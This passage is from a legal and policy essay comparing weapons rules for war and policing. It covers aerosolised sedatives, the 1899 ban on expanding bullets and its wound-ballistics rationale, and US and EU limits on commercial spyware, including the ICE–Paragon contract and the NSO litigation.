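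The Red Cross also worries that sedatives held for policing could be used in war, because police operations sometimes turn into armed conflict. Crowley found that Russian research continued after the siege and included computer models of how "calmatives" would act on groups in enclosed spaces. Australia and Switzerland led an effort to close the gap in the ban, and in December 2015 Australia presented a paper on the subject with 21 co-sponsors.

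Six years later, in December 2021, the treaty's members decided by majority vote, over Russia's opposition, that the aerosolised use of chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. This narrowed the exemption without amending the treaty. The decision covers only chemicals spread through the air, not a drug delivered to one person by dart or injection. Crowley had already reported that China possessed such targeted weapons and that Israel had reportedly used them.

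## Expanding bullets in war and in policing

Tear gas and expanding bullets are the only two kinds of weapon that police use but international law expressly forbids in combat, according to *Permitted for law enforcement purposes but prohibited in the conduct of hostilities*, the 2017 article that compares them. The bullet ban is older and has been better observed. It is based on the wound an expanding bullet makes, not on the risk of escalation, which is one of the main reasons for keeping gas out of war.

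### The Declaration of 1899

Until the middle of the nineteenth century, bullets were usually soft lead, which tended to flatten in the body. In 1874 Sweden proposed that governments renounce such bullets, as European governments had renounced explosive bullets in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. The proposal failed because harder bullets would have cost too much. Armies then adopted smokeless powder, which fired bullets so fast that they needed a jacket of harder metal, and jacketed bullets mostly kept their shape. *Old Laws, New Bullets* (Trobec, 2026) explains that a ban became possible only once armies already had this substitute.

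In British India, the new .303 bullet of the Lee-Metford rifle often went straight through a man and left him able to fight. In 1895 the arsenal at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, began cutting back the bullet's jacket at the tip so that the soft core spread on impact. British troops used expanding bullets on India's north-west frontier and in Sudan.

In 1899 Tsar Nicholas II called a peace conference at The Hague to limit armaments, and the Swiss and Dutch delegations put dum-dum bullets on its agenda. The parties to the resulting Declaration agreed not to use "bullets which expand or flatten easily in the human body", such as those whose jacket leaves part of the core bare or has cuts in it. The conference adopted the Declaration by 22 votes to 2, with Britain and the United States voting against and Portugal abstaining.

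The British delegate, Sir John Ardagh, said that jacketed bullets did not protect soldiers from a determined enemy, and he defended the dum-dum for use against "savage races". A Russian delegate, Arthur Raffalovich, answered that such ideas went against the humanitarian spirit of the age. But some supporters of the ban also distinguished between colonial and European enemies. The German surgeon Friedrich von Esmarch appealed to the conference to prohibit the bullets, but thought they were perhaps excusable against "fanatical barbarians". He mainly worried that they would be used in European wars.

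National interest also helped the ban pass. Few armies except Britain's used expanding bullets in combat, so most delegations could vote against them without giving up a weapon they used. Chas (2026), in *Against the laws of humanity*, discusses both this interest and the real horror the bullets caused. The scientific evidence was thin. Another German surgeon, Paul von Bruns, had fired expanding bullets into animal carcasses and reported terrible wounds, but his British critics objected that he had used German-made soft-nosed Mauser bullets. Captain William Crozier, an American delegate, complained that the conference had condemned the dum-dum without proof. He was right about the experiment, but British troops had seen the dum-dum itself at work in several campaigns, and it was designed to wound more severely.

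### How the ban outgrew its text

The Declaration, reproduced in the UK government's *Accession of the United Kingdom to the Declarations Signed at The Hague* (1907), bound its parties only in a war between two or more of them, and stopped binding them as soon as a state outside the agreement joined either side. The ban therefore depended on the target as well as the setting, and it did not cover colonial campaigns. Britain could have signed in 1899 and kept firing dum-dums at Afghans and Sudanese without breaching it. One practical obstacle was that its army would then have needed different ammunition for different enemies, an idea that two British writers of the time, J. B. Hamilton and Arthur Barker, dismissed as absurd.

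Britain did not join the ban at first, but it largely complied. In the Boer War of 1899 to 1902 it went back to the ordinary jacketed bullet, although neither it nor the Boer republics had signed the ban. British newspapers had defended the dum-dum before the war, but almost none did so during it. By the time Britain acceded, on 30 August 1907, it had abandoned all plans to use expanding bullets in combat. Portugal had acceded the day before, and the United States never did.

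Twenty-eight states joined the Declaration in the early twentieth century, and six more succeeded to it later. *Expanding Bullets (Rule 77)*, part of the Red Cross study of customary law (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2005), concludes that the ban now binds every state, whether or not it joined, in civil wars as well as wars between states. In 1998 the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court made the use of expanding bullets a war crime in international conflicts, and in 2010 a review conference amended the Statute to cover conflicts within a state. The ban now applies to an army putting down an armed uprising, the use for which the dum-dum was made and which the ban originally exempted.

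Governments also seem to have obeyed the ban. In *The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning expanding bullets*, Coupland and Loye (2003) report that they knew of no proven violations, despite allegations over the previous century. That is a remarkable record for a weapons ban, but allegations based on wounds are hard to confirm, because an ordinary rifle bullet can also cause a dreadful wound if it tumbles or breaks up inside the body. A few breaches could therefore have escaped notice. However, open-tipped cartridges are easy to recognise once somebody picks one up, so an army that issued them widely would probably have been caught.

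Armies also gave up little by obeying the ban on expanding bullets. W. Hays Parks, an American specialist in the law of war, argued that armies used jacketed bullets before and after 1899 mainly because other kinds did not work reliably in military weapons. This cannot be the whole explanation, since Britain issued dum-dums for several years and gave them up amid public revulsion. But the fate of the 1868 ban on small explosive projectiles suggests that it matters a great deal how much armies lose by complying. Armies came to want these projectiles for use against aircraft and vehicles, and the ban shrank until, on most accounts, it covered only their use against people. The ban on expanding bullets has lasted, as Trobec notes, and no comparable military need arose to weaken it.

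### What the bullet does

A moving bullet carries kinetic energy equal to half its mass times the square of its speed:

E = ½mv²

Mass is in kilograms, speed in metres per second and energy in joules. A bullet of 8 grams that leaves a pistol at 350 metres per second therefore carries ½ × 0.008 × 350², or 490 joules. Doubling the mass would double that figure, and doubling the speed would quadruple it. This is why rifles are so much more powerful than pistols, as the muzzle energies in the 2017 article show:

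| Cartridge | Typical weapon | Energy on leaving the barrel |
|---|---|---|
| .303 British with the modified bullet | British army rifle of the 1890s | 3,136 joules |
| 7.62 × 51 mm NATO | Military rifle | 3,272 joules |
| 5.56 × 45 mm NATO and two Kalashnikov cartridges | Assault rifle | More than 1,400 joules |
| 9 × 19 mm | Police pistol | 490 joules |

The damage a bullet does depends on how much of its energy it gives up in the body. As it slows, it pushes the surrounding flesh aside and opens a large cavity, which collapses within milliseconds. The stretching can pulp muscle, tear blood vessels and break bones that the bullet never touched. *The Swiss draft Protocol on Small-Calibre Weapon Systems* (Prokosch, 1995) cites wartime research at Princeton which found that the size of the cavity is proportional to the energy delivered.

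The first jacketed .303 bullets kept their shape and transferred about 20 percent of their energy to the body as they passed through. The dum-dum flattened into a mushroom shape and transferred about 80 percent. At full muzzle energy, those shares are roughly 630 and 2,500 joules. A 9 mm police bullet that expands and stops inside the body transfers all of its energy, but that is only 490 joules, less than the jacketed rifle bullet that the Declaration left lawful.

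Coupland and Loye estimate that, where surgery is available, an abdominal wound kills about 12 percent of patients if the bullet has 500 joules of energy, and more than 50 percent, perhaps nearer 90, if it has 3,000. Coupland's earlier analysis of Red Cross surgical records, from hospitals that many patients reached only after some hours, suggests that the risk rises steeply over a narrow range of energy. Mortality was under 20 percent when the bullet had transferred less than 1,100 joules to the body, but reached 60 percent at 1,400 and 80 percent at 1,500. Police pistol bullets carry far less energy than this, but assault rifle bullets carry this much or more, so the risk of death from a soldier's rifle depends heavily on whether the bullet passes through the body or stops in it.

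### Why police may use what soldiers may not

Police want a bullet that stops in the person they shoot, because one that passes through may kill somebody behind. They also want it to leave the suspect unable to shoot back. The usual case for police use is that an expanding bullet at pistol energies can do both without making the kind of wound that alarmed the delegates in 1899.

Another argument is that the law tolerates worse wounds in policing because it permits so few shootings. In war, a soldier may fire at an enemy combatant who poses no immediate threat, unless the combatant has surrendered or been disabled. The UN's principles on police firearms allow intentional killing only when it is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". ICRC's *The Use of Weapons and Equipment in Law Enforcement Operations* (2020) adds that armies fire far more bullets than police do, so allowing expanding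 bullets in war would cause much more suffering than allowing them in policing.

A city under attack is full of bystanders, so concern for them does not by itself explain why the rules for war and policing differ. The legal scholar Nils Melzer suggests that the law of war tolerates more incidental harm to civilians than police law does. The 2017 article accepts this as part of the explanation but calls it imperfect. The rules on when to shoot do more to explain the difference, because they fit the principle behind the Declaration that in war it is enough to disable the enemy. For most military purposes, it doesn't matter if a soldier collapses a minute after being hit, whereas police need a gunman who is about to shoot a hostage to drop at once. Some soldiers face the same problem at close quarters, which was Ardagh's complaint, so the argument describes the typical case in each setting but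 has exceptions in both.

#### The sniper

On 26 March 2000, a Swiss man named Ewald K. barricaded himself in his apartment with a weapon after seriously wounding a policeman. A police sniper killed him with an expanding bullet fired from a military rifle, in effect a dum-dum. The energy argument cannot justify that choice, because an expanding 7.62 mm rifle bullet deposits more than six times as much energy as an expanding 9 mm pistol bullet, by the ICRC's figures.

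The second argument can still justify it, if Ewald K. was an imminent threat to life and the police had no gentler way to stop him. So the permission for police depends on their obeying strict rules about killing, rather than on low energy. Where police do not obey such rules, their use of an expanding rifle bullet is no more justified than a soldier's.

#### The hostage rescue

American forces have used expanding bullets in hostage rescues and counter-terrorism operations, some of them during armed conflicts. If the kidnappers are ordinary criminals in a war zone, the rescue is police work even if soldiers carry it out. A rescue from members of an enemy force is harder to classify.

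The 2017 article argues that police rules should govern this case too, because the rules of combat don't suit a rescue. Those rules require commanders to weigh the military advantage of an attack against the civilians it may kill. They treat the hostages' lives as a limit on the operation, although saving those lives is its whole purpose, and they leave out the harm that doing nothing may cause if the kidnappers execute everyone. Under police rules, the rescuers could use expanding bullets but could kill only when strictly necessary to save lives.

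This is persuasive for the rescue itself, though the article does not allow tear gas in a rescue from enemy forces. The two positions are consistent only because gas, unlike a bullet, carries a risk of escalation.

The exception could also leave the ban with little effect, since an army could describe many attacks as protecting civilians. The article would limit the exception to planned special operations. An occupying soldier may have to stop an assault on a civilian and fight off a guerrilla attack in the same afternoon, and nobody can expect him to change ammunition in between. The ICRC likewise warns governments to keep police bullets out of combat, especially where the same forces handle both policing and combat.

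The law is unsettled on whether the war crime of using expanding bullets covers soldiers on law enforcement missions. *ICC Statute Article 8(2)(b)(xix)* (Dahl, 2017), a lecture by Norway's former top military lawyer, leaves the question open. Dahl would consider what alternatives the soldier had, and sees little sense in prosecuting someone whose lawful options would have put more civilians at risk.

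### Legitimacy transfer

In full, the argument from legitimacy transfer has four steps:

1. The standard of humanity in peacetime is at least as high as in war. The International Court of Justice said as much in 1949, when it called elementary considerations of humanity "even more exacting in peace than in war".
2. Police use the weapon in peacetime, on their own fellow citizens, and the law accepts it.
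3. The weapon is therefore not inhumane.
4. The law therefore has no good reason to forbid it to soldiers.

Hamilton and Barker made an early version of this argument about dum-dum bullets. If soldiers could use them on "black" men, they wrote, "it cannot be wrong to use them on 'white' ones". McNamara and the US secretary of state, Dean Rusk, relied on the same argument in March 1965 to defend the use of tear gas in Vietnam. The US Defense Department's 2015 *Law of War Manual* applies it to expanding bullets, arguing that their wide use by police supports the conclusion that states do not regard them as "inherently inhumane or needlessly cruel".

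Civil society groups have applied the same reasoning in reverse, arguing that if a bullet is too cruel for the battlefield, no police force should fire it at citizens. Critics of the police made the same argument about tear gas during the 2014 unrest in Ferguson, Missouri. Both sides assume that the rules for war and policing should match, but they disagree about which existing rule is wrong.

The second step fails when the military and police weapons are not the same, as with the adamsite in Vietnam. A police pistol bullet likewise has less than a sixth of the dum-dum's energy. The third step proves less than it seems to, because a weapon may be acceptable only in the conditions of police work, just as a scalpel is lawful in an operating theatre for reasons that do not apply in a street fight. The fourth step assumes that cruelty is the only reason for a ban, which is false for tear gas.

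The manual's version of the argument is more careful than the one from 1965, and partly right. If every expanding bullet were cruel by nature, police use would be very hard to defend. The 2017 article accepts this, and so in a sense did Crozier, who told the 1899 conference that somebody might invent a bullet that expanded evenly and did not wound cruelly. But the manual uses police practice as evidence of what governments believe, and that practice supports a different conclusion. France and Switzerland, as parties to the Declaration, forbid expanding bullets to their soldiers but issue them to their police, so they evidently think that the two uses differ.

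Legitimacy transfer is therefore a fair reply to the claim that a weapon is wrong in all circumstances, but a poor reply to a ban based on particular circumstances. For expanding bullets, it supports at most giving soldiers ammunition about as powerful as what police carry.

### The American position

The US Defense Department's 2015 manual denies that the law of war prohibits expanding bullets as such and accepts a ban only on those "calculated to cause superfluous injury". The department cites police practice in support of this position, along with two other grounds. The Declaration binds only its parties, and a 2013 review by the department concluded that the ban had not become customary law.

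Just Security's *The DOD Law of War Manual Returns Hollow Point Bullets*, a 2015 post by an American military lawyer, welcomes this as a major shift in policy. The US Army had long taught its lawyers that hollow-point bullets were unlawful in combat, which suggests that it had treated the ban as binding. This is a difficulty for the manual's position. The post defends the change partly as a way to protect civilians. It argues that jacketed bullets ricocheted or went through their targets and hit bystanders in the cities of Iraq and Afghanistan, and that the law requires armies to take all feasible precautions against such harm.

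The 2017 article replies that an army may not inflict crueller wounds on enemy soldiers to make civilians safer, because the International Court of Justice treats the protection of civilians and the ban on unnecessary suffering as equally fundamental. This reply applies to rifles, but it is much weaker for 9 mm pistols, because the wound is no worse than the one police inflict.

The first practical result was a 2015 Defense Department competition for a new sidearm able to fire expanding bullets. The Army later adopted a hollow-point round for the pistol it chose. Of the two arguments for police use, only the one about energy supports the Army's choice, because the hollow-point round has far less energy than the rifle bullets its soldiers already fire. The argument from strict rules does not apply, since a soldier with a pistol may still shoot an enemy who threatens nobody.

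Most governments that have stated a view reject the American one. The military manuals of Britain, Canada and Australia all prohibit expanding bullets in combat. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck found in 2005 that no state claimed a right to use them, and that the only possible exception was the United States, whose practice was "ambiguous". The American manual has since removed much of that ambiguity. One state's dissent does not undo a customary rule that the others follow, but the United States has one of the world's largest armies, and other governments could copy its reasoning.

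Both sides can find support in the Rome Statute. It lists the use of expanding bullets as a war crime, in almost the same words as the 1899 declaration. However, the court's Elements of Crimes, which set out what a prosecutor must prove, require the accused to have known that the bullets "would uselessly aggravate suffering or the wounding effect". The Defense Department infers that the crime covers only expanding bullets that are needlessly cruel. One could equally read the clause as a test of what the shooter knew, which leaves open how many expanding bullets are cruel.

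### Banning the wound instead of the bullet

Both sides would have less to argue about if the Declaration defined banned bullets by the injuries they cause. It instead describes how a bullet behaves and gives examples of its construction, so it forbids a weak pistol bullet that expands but permits a powerful rifle bullet that does the same damage by turning sideways. Coupland and Loye conclude that following the Declaration's strict wording does not always achieve its purpose.

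In 1967 a US Army engineer, Eugene Roecker, wrote that the rules prohibited bullets that deform in flesh, and that the best lawful design was often thought to be one that gave up as much energy as possible through drag. Prokosch points out that such a bullet would be lawful even if its effect matched a dum-dum's. Below about 600 metres per second, jacketed bullets tumble but stay whole. Above that speed, the stress of tumbling squeezes lead out of the base and may snap the bullet in two. Dahl thinks the war crime of using expanding bullets does not cover bullets that wound by tumbling, though Germany and some other countries forbid them under their own rules.

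In August 1994 Switzerland proposed a different kind of ban, as a new protocol to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons. It would have prohibited small-calibre weapons and ammunition that, at ranges of 25 metres or more, transfer more than 20 joules per centimetre to the body over the first 15 centimetres of the wound. A bullet that gave up its energy evenly could transfer up to 300 joules over that distance.

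The numbers follow from how bullets move. A bullet wobbles as it leaves the barrel, and for the first 10 to 20 metres the angle at which it would strike varies between about half a degree and three degrees. Two identical bullets can make very different wounds at close range, depending on where in the wobble they hit. Farther out, spin steadies the bullets and differences between designs become clear. The depth matters because a well-designed jacketed bullet travels some way nose-first before it turns. In a small number of test firings, the standard 7.62 mm NATO bullet went 19 centimetres before it began to release energy quickly, and had deposited 600 joules by 22 centimetres. Such a bullet can do great damage, but it has often passed the organs in its path or left the body before it turns.

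Laboratories could run the test cheaply by firing into soap or gelatin, which have about the density of flesh. A Swedish proposal of 1976 had tried to limit the angle of tumbling directly, which would have required high-speed photography or X-rays. The Swiss version did not deal with bullets that hit bone, though hitting bone can destabilise a bullet and make it fragment sooner.

If the same limit had applied to everyone, it might have banned some police ammunition. A 9 mm bullet that lost all its 490 joules within 15 centimetres would average almost 33 joules per centimetre, well over the threshold, although it might have slowed by the time it had flown 25 metres. Switzerland renewed its proposal in a working paper, *Protocol on Wound Ballistics Regulations for Small Calibre Weapons and Ammunition* (2000). Swissinfo's *Swiss take aim at “dum-dum” bullets* reported that when Switzerland took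 the issue to the convention's second review conference, some of its own cantonal police forces wanted to use expanding bullets.

Governments never adopted the protocol. The convention's later additions deal with blinding lasers and explosives left behind after a war. An obvious obstacle was that the Swiss limit could have ruled out rifles that armies already owned, whereas almost no country except Britain had to give anything up under the 1899 ban. A rule based on a bullet's effects would also be harder to enforce in the field. Anyone can see that a cartridge has an open tip, but checking whether a jacketed bullet would break the Swiss limit requires firing it into a block of soap.

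## Limits on who may buy spyware

Commercial spyware is software that lets a buyer secretly take over a phone or computer. Private firms sell it, mainly to governments. Unlike an open-tipped cartridge, which anyone can pick up as evidence, spyware usually leaves the phone's owner with nothing to show and no reason to look. The main American rules limit who may buy spyware and from whom, because a purchase leaves records even when the hacking does not.

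An attack starts from a flaw in the phone's software that the manufacturer has not yet fixed. With a "zero-click" tool, the owner does not have to open a link. In two attacks on European journalists, a malicious photo or video shared through an iCloud link was enough to infect an iPhone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICE Reinstates Contract with Spyware Vendor Paragon*. The software can then copy messages, photos and location data and switch on the microphone and camera, according to a letter from Senator Gary Peters of the Senate's homeland security committee (HSGAC, 2026). Encrypted apps such as Signal and WhatsApp do not prevent this, because they protect messages in transit and the spyware reads them on the phone. Cooper Quintin, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, advises people to install updates promptly. If a phone is up to date, the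 vendor has to use a flaw that nobody has fixed, and such flaws are expensive.

### Executive Order 14093, clause by clause

*Executive Order 14093* (Biden, 2023) barred US federal agencies from "operational use" of commercial spyware that poses certain risks. Operational use means gaining remote access to a computer, without the consent of its user, administrator or owner, to take its contents, record sound or video, or track its location. Section 2(b) also barred agencies from asking a third party to do this for them.

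The order treats access as remote only if it comes through an outside network while the agency does not physically have the device, so it does not cover an agent who seizes a phone and breaks into it at a desk. In September 2026 The Daily Beast's *ICE Quietly Splurges Cash on Phone-Hacking Technology* reported that the Trump administration had approved $96 million for phone-hacking systems for immigration agents. Raw Story's *ICE sank close to $100 million into Israeli phone-hacking tech* (2026) identified the supplier as Cellebrite, whose best-known tools copy data from phones that officers have in hand. By comparison, the spyware contract that was much disputed in Washington was worth $2 million.

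Section 2(l) also exempts testing, research, cybersecurity work and criminal investigations into the illegal sale or use of spyware.

The order groups the risks that trigger the ban under two headings:

| Risk | Facts that may indicate it |
|---|---|
| To the security of the US government | Foreigners have used or acquired the product to break into US government computers |
| | The vendor keeps or passes on customers' data without permission, or has disclosed non-public information about the government |
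| | A foreign government or person that spies on the United States controls the vendor |
| Of improper use by foreigners | A foreign government or person has used any of the vendor's spyware to suppress journalists, activists or political opponents |
| | A foreign government or person has used it to track an American without proper legal authority |
| | The vendor supplies governments that State Department reports credibly accuse of systematic repression |

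None of these facts concerns misuse by an American agency. Immigration officers who used a product to read lawful protesters' messages might violate the Constitution, but that would not make the product riskier under the order.

In addition to the facts in the table, an agency must consider under section 2(a)(iii) whether the vendor knew of the risk and whether it took suitable measures, such as cancelling a contract. A vendor whose customers have abused its product can therefore become acceptable again.

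The agency that wants the spyware makes the decision. One of six senior officials, among them the attorney general, the secretary of homeland security and the director of the CIA, must certify that the product poses no significant risk of either kind. Only the attorney general may delegate the certification, and only to the deputy attorney general. The agency then notifies the president's national security adviser and waits up to seven days. In extraordinary circumstances, the same six officials can waive the ban for up to a year if there is no feasible alternative. Nobody outside the government can sue to enforce the order, and a later president can revoke it without Congress's approval.

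Crowell & Moring's *Spy Games* (2023), a law firm's note to clients written the day after Biden signed the order, stresses that it is not a blanket ban. The order does not cover spyware the government builds for itself. It does not mention state or local police, so a city police department may buy a product that the FBI may not. Federal agencies may still use any commercial product they judge to be low-risk.

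Exempting government-built tools makes sense if the worry is the vendor. A firm that also serves a hostile government could reveal whom the United States is watching, and an American purchase helps pay for products that other customers abuse. Neither reason explains the exemption for city police, who could expose an investigation or fund an abusive vendor just as easily. They are probably exempt because a president can direct federal agencies by order but generally cannot direct a city's police.

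### The Paragon contract

The order had its best-documented test when Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US immigration enforcement agency, signed a contract with Paragon Solutions. Ehud Schneorson, a former commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit, founded Paragon in 2019 with backing from Ehud Barak, a former prime minister. Its main product, Graphite, is a zero-click tool. The dates are as follows:

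- 27 September 2024: ICE signs a $2 million contract with Paragon's American branch for hardware and "perpetual license software".
- 8 October 2024: the government issues a stop-work order while the White House reviews whether the deal complies with the executive order.
- December 2024: news outlets report that AE Industrial Partners, a Florida investment firm, has bought Paragon for $500 million and will merge it with an American company, REDLattice.
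- 30 August 2025: the Trump administration lifts the stop-work order.
- 20 January 2026: a procurement notice closes out the contract.
- 1 April 2026: ICE tells Congress that it has approved the use of a spyware tool and that it complies with the order.

The government stopped the deal within eleven days of signing it, so the order could work quickly when the White House wanted it to. It is unclear whether the review ever reached a conclusion. Access Now, a digital rights group, points out that lifting the halt does not show that anyone finished it, and the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, worried that parts of the government were ignoring their own vetting rules.

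Quintin suspects that the sale to an American investor made the difference, and he calls it an "end run around the executive order". The sale may well have helped politically, but it matters less under the order's text than he suggests. Foreign control is only one fact on the list, and it counts only if the controlling government or person is spying on the United States. The facts about improper use depend on what foreign customers have done with the vendor's products, whoever owns the vendor. There was much more evidence about this by August 2025 than when ICE signed.

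### What Italy did with Graphite

Early in 2025 WhatsApp, the messaging service owned by Meta, disclosed that someone had used Paragon's Graphite spyware to target about 90 of its users in various countries, including journalists and activists. In June, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, published the first forensic evidence that Graphite had infected the iPhones of at least two European journalists, including the Italian Ciro Pellegrino. The researchers also found an indicator that linked both infections to the same Paragon customer.

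A few days earlier COPASIR, the Italian parliament's intelligence committee, had confirmed that the Italian government used Graphite on two men, Luca Casarini and Giuseppe Caccia. Access Now describes the two non-journalists targeted in Italy as working for organisations that rescue refugees at sea. It also blames Italian authorities for attacks on at least three journalists, but the committee's confirmation covered only Casarini and Caccia. Still, Paragon says it sells only to government agencies, so finding Graphite on a phone strongly suggests a government customer.

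The journalist Francesco Cancellato was another target of the same spyware. Paragon offered to help find out who had attacked him, but Italy declined. Paragon said it then ended its Italian contracts. Italy's security intelligence department denied this, and said the offer was declined because of risks to national security and to its standing with foreign partners. The committee instead said that it had turned down Paragon's help because it wanted direct access to the company's databases.

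If Paragon did cut off a customer for abuse, a US official could fairly count that as the kind of remedy described in section 2(a)(iii) of the American order. The case for clearing Paragon is weaker if Italy's denial is correct. Nobody outside the US government knows whether ICE or the White House considered either version.

Italy is a democracy, a NATO member and presumably a customer that a careful vendor would accept. 404 Media's *We Sued ICE to Get Its Spyware Contract* cites documents released by ICE in which Paragon says it sells only to intelligence and police agencies in listed countries that have passed its checks on democracy, human rights and the rule of law. Paragon's Graphite spyware still reached activists' phones. The main danger with tear gas is that a lawful police supply leaks to soldiers, but with Graphite the permitted buyer chose the wrong targets, which a rule about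 who may buy does little to prevent.

The number of possible buyers is also growing. In April 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimated that about 100 countries have spyware and other intrusion tools that could be used against British devices, according to Michigan Public's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026). The figure counts countries with access to such tools, whether or not they have abused them, and it includes more than commercial spyware. But it suggests that a vendor would still have many other potential customers if the United States refused to buy from it.

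### What ICE has admitted

In October 2025, three House Democrats wrote to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, to ask whom ICE was targeting with spyware, under what legal authority and with what safeguards. Todd Lyons, then the acting head of ICE, confirmed in his reply that he had approved the purchase and operational use of "cutting-edge technological tools" by Homeland Security Investigations, ICE's criminal investigation branch (ICE, 2026). He said the purpose was to disrupt foreign terrorist organisations, especially those that traffic fentanyl and communicate through encrypted platforms.

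NPR's *ICE acknowledges it is using powerful spyware* (2026) and Access Now both took Lyons's letter as an admission that ICE was using Graphite. That is a reasonable guess, because the lawmakers had asked about Graphite, but Lyons named no product.

In the letter, Lyons wrote "I certified", but the order assigns that duty in his department to the secretary of homeland security and does not let the secretary delegate it. The secretary may have signed a separate certification that Lyons did not mention. If not, ICE skipped the step meant to make a senior official answerable for the decision.

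Lyons also certified that ICE's "operational use of the specific tool" posed no significant risk of improper use by foreigners. Under the order, the test is whether the spyware itself poses that risk, which requires looking at what other governments do with it. Lyons described a much easier test, since ICE's own use would hardly ever lead a foreign government to use the spyware improperly. This may be loose drafting. The full certification would show whether it is, but ICE has not published it.

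In May 2026 DHS told NPR that ICE had no relationship with Paragon or the company that acquired it (*DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions*, 2026). It would not say whether ICE still had access to Paragon's tools, for example through a reseller, or whether it used another vendor. ICE may have kept access after the contract closed, because the software came with a perpetual licence. But without new ways to break into updated phones, an old copy of Graphite would probably lose much of its value.

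A good deal else remains unknown:

- whether ICE ever used Graphite at all
- whether it uses spyware inside the United States, and on whom
- whether its agents obtain a warrant first

The department says that its methods comply with the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans from unreasonable searches, but it has released little that would let anyone check. Rep. Summer Lee's office reported in *Rep. Summer Lee, Colleagues Slam DHS Response* (2026) that ICE provided none of the legal analyses, policy documents or oversight records the lawmakers had requested. ICE found 673 pages that might answer 404 Media's request for records and in June 2026 released 77 of them, heavily redacted. In July, Peters complained that his committee's staff had been asking for a briefing since December 2025, and he sent eleven more sets of questions.

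One of the released pages gives a reason for concern about relabelling. In a passage written for ICE, Paragon offers to support a mission of "enforcing the nation's immigration and customs laws", which covers far more people than the terrorists and traffickers in Lyons's letter. This could be standard sales language, so it is weak evidence of what ICE planned. The limit in the letter is not very firm either, because the executive branch decides which groups count as foreign terrorist organisations. President Trump has already added several drug cartels to the list. Representative Summer Lee, one of the three lawmakers, fears that officials could stretch the definition of terrorism to cover the president's opponents. In May 2026 the administration published a counterterrorism strategy that named "violent left-wing extremists" alongside cartels and Islamist groups. The strategy does not add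 any group to the list of foreign terrorist organisations, but it makes her concern more plausible.

### Other ways to draw the line

Governments and courts have tried at least four other kinds of limit, each of which leaves something different out:

| Rule | What it restricts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| US trade blacklist (the Entity List) | American firms' business with a named vendor | Sales to foreign governments; vendors not on the list |
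| US Treasury sanctions | Dealings with named people and companies | The same trade carried on by others |
| Court order in WhatsApp's case against NSO Group | One vendor's use of one app | Other vendors; other ways into a phone |
| Article 4 of the European Media Freedom Act | EU governments' use of spyware on journalists | Other targets; journalists in some serious criminal cases |

#### The blacklist and the sanctions

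NSO Group is an Israeli company that makes Pegasus, the best-known commercial spyware. Researchers found Pegasus on the phones of people close to the murdered journalist Jamal Khashoggi. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021) announced that the Commerce Department had blacklisted NSO and another Israeli firm, Candiru, for supplying spyware to foreign governments. The department said those governments had used the spyware against officials, journalists and activists, among others.

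NSO was still on the list in June 2026, when *WhatsApp Discovers NSO Group-Linked Spearphishing Attempts* (Muncaster, 2026) described it as blacklisted. The company has spent close to $8 million on lobbying in the United States since 2020, and its main goal seems to be getting off the list. In late 2025 it announced that American investors had acquired it, and it named David Friedman, Trump's former ambassador to Israel, as chairman.

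NSO Group also wants American agencies as customers. In a court filing, it said it was "reasonably foreseeable" that one of them would use Pegasus. The New York Times reported that the FBI tested Pegasus in 2020 and 2021. Removing the company from the blacklist would not by itself allow a federal agency to use the product, because Executive Order 14093 would still apply, and the misuse that led to the blacklisting would still count against the product.

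The government has already loosened the sanctions. In 2024 the Treasury sanctioned people connected with Intellexa, the maker of a spyware tool called Predator. In December 2025 it lifted the sanctions on three senior figures. A Greek court convicted one of the three in February 2026 in connection with Predator abuses in Greece.

A rule that names vendors must also keep up with a complicated market. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) mapped 435 connected entities in 42 countries. The executive order partly addresses this by defining "furnishing" spyware to include reselling, repackaging and rebranding it. A blacklist doesn't restrict a new company until officials add its name, whereas the order applies to any vendor with a disqualifying history, if officials look for it.

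#### The court order

WhatsApp sued NSO over a 2019 campaign in which attackers used WhatsApp's servers to send Pegasus to 1,400 users. A federal court in California ruled for WhatsApp in late 2024. In October 2025 Judge Phyllis Hamilton permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp. She also cut the damages a jury had awarded, leaving NSO owing $4.4 million. CyberScoop reported that she did so because she thought there had been too few cases of smartphone surveillance to call NSO's conduct "particularly egregious".

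This order is narrower than the others because it protects a single app, but broader because it makes no exception for NSO's lawful customers. Even a police force with a warrant may not have NSO break in through WhatsApp. NSO warned that the injunction would put it out of business, but Hamilton refused that December to suspend it during NSO's appeal, according to MLex's *NSO loses bid to stay US injunction* (2025). NSO was still operating a year after the injunction, so either its warning was exaggerated or it found other ways into phones.

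Enforcing the injunction has been difficult. In June 2026 WhatsApp accused NSO of new attempts to trick its users and asked Hamilton to hold the company in contempt. *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) reports that she refused on 16 October. WhatsApp had relied on one security engineer's testimony, and Hamilton said it had taken "a calculated risk" by limiting the detail in its evidence. WhatsApp presumably limited the detail to avoid teaching attackers how it detects them. Her ruling shows only that WhatsApp did not prove a breach by clear and convincing evidence, not that NSO obeyed the injunction.

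The injunction therefore remains in place for now. NSO has appealed the finding of liability, the injunction and the damages. The Knight Institute filed a supporting brief in May (*WhatsApp v. NSO Group*, 2026).

#### Protecting the target

Article 4 of the European Media Freedom Act, an EU regulation adopted in 2024, bars governments from putting intrusive surveillance software on devices used by media organisations or their editorial staff. It also protects people who might have information about journalists' sources because of their regular or professional contact with those organisations or staff. The ban covers any such software, so a government cannot avoid it by switching vendors or writing its own.

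The exception is fairly wide. A government may use spyware on a journalist if national or EU law provides for it, an overriding public interest justifies it in the particular case, and a court or another independent authority approves, normally in advance. The investigation must also concern a serious crime. For offences on the EU's arrest-warrant list, which includes terrorism and trafficking, the maximum sentence must be at least three years, and for other offences at least five. Spyware must be a last resort, after milder measures such as an ordinary search.

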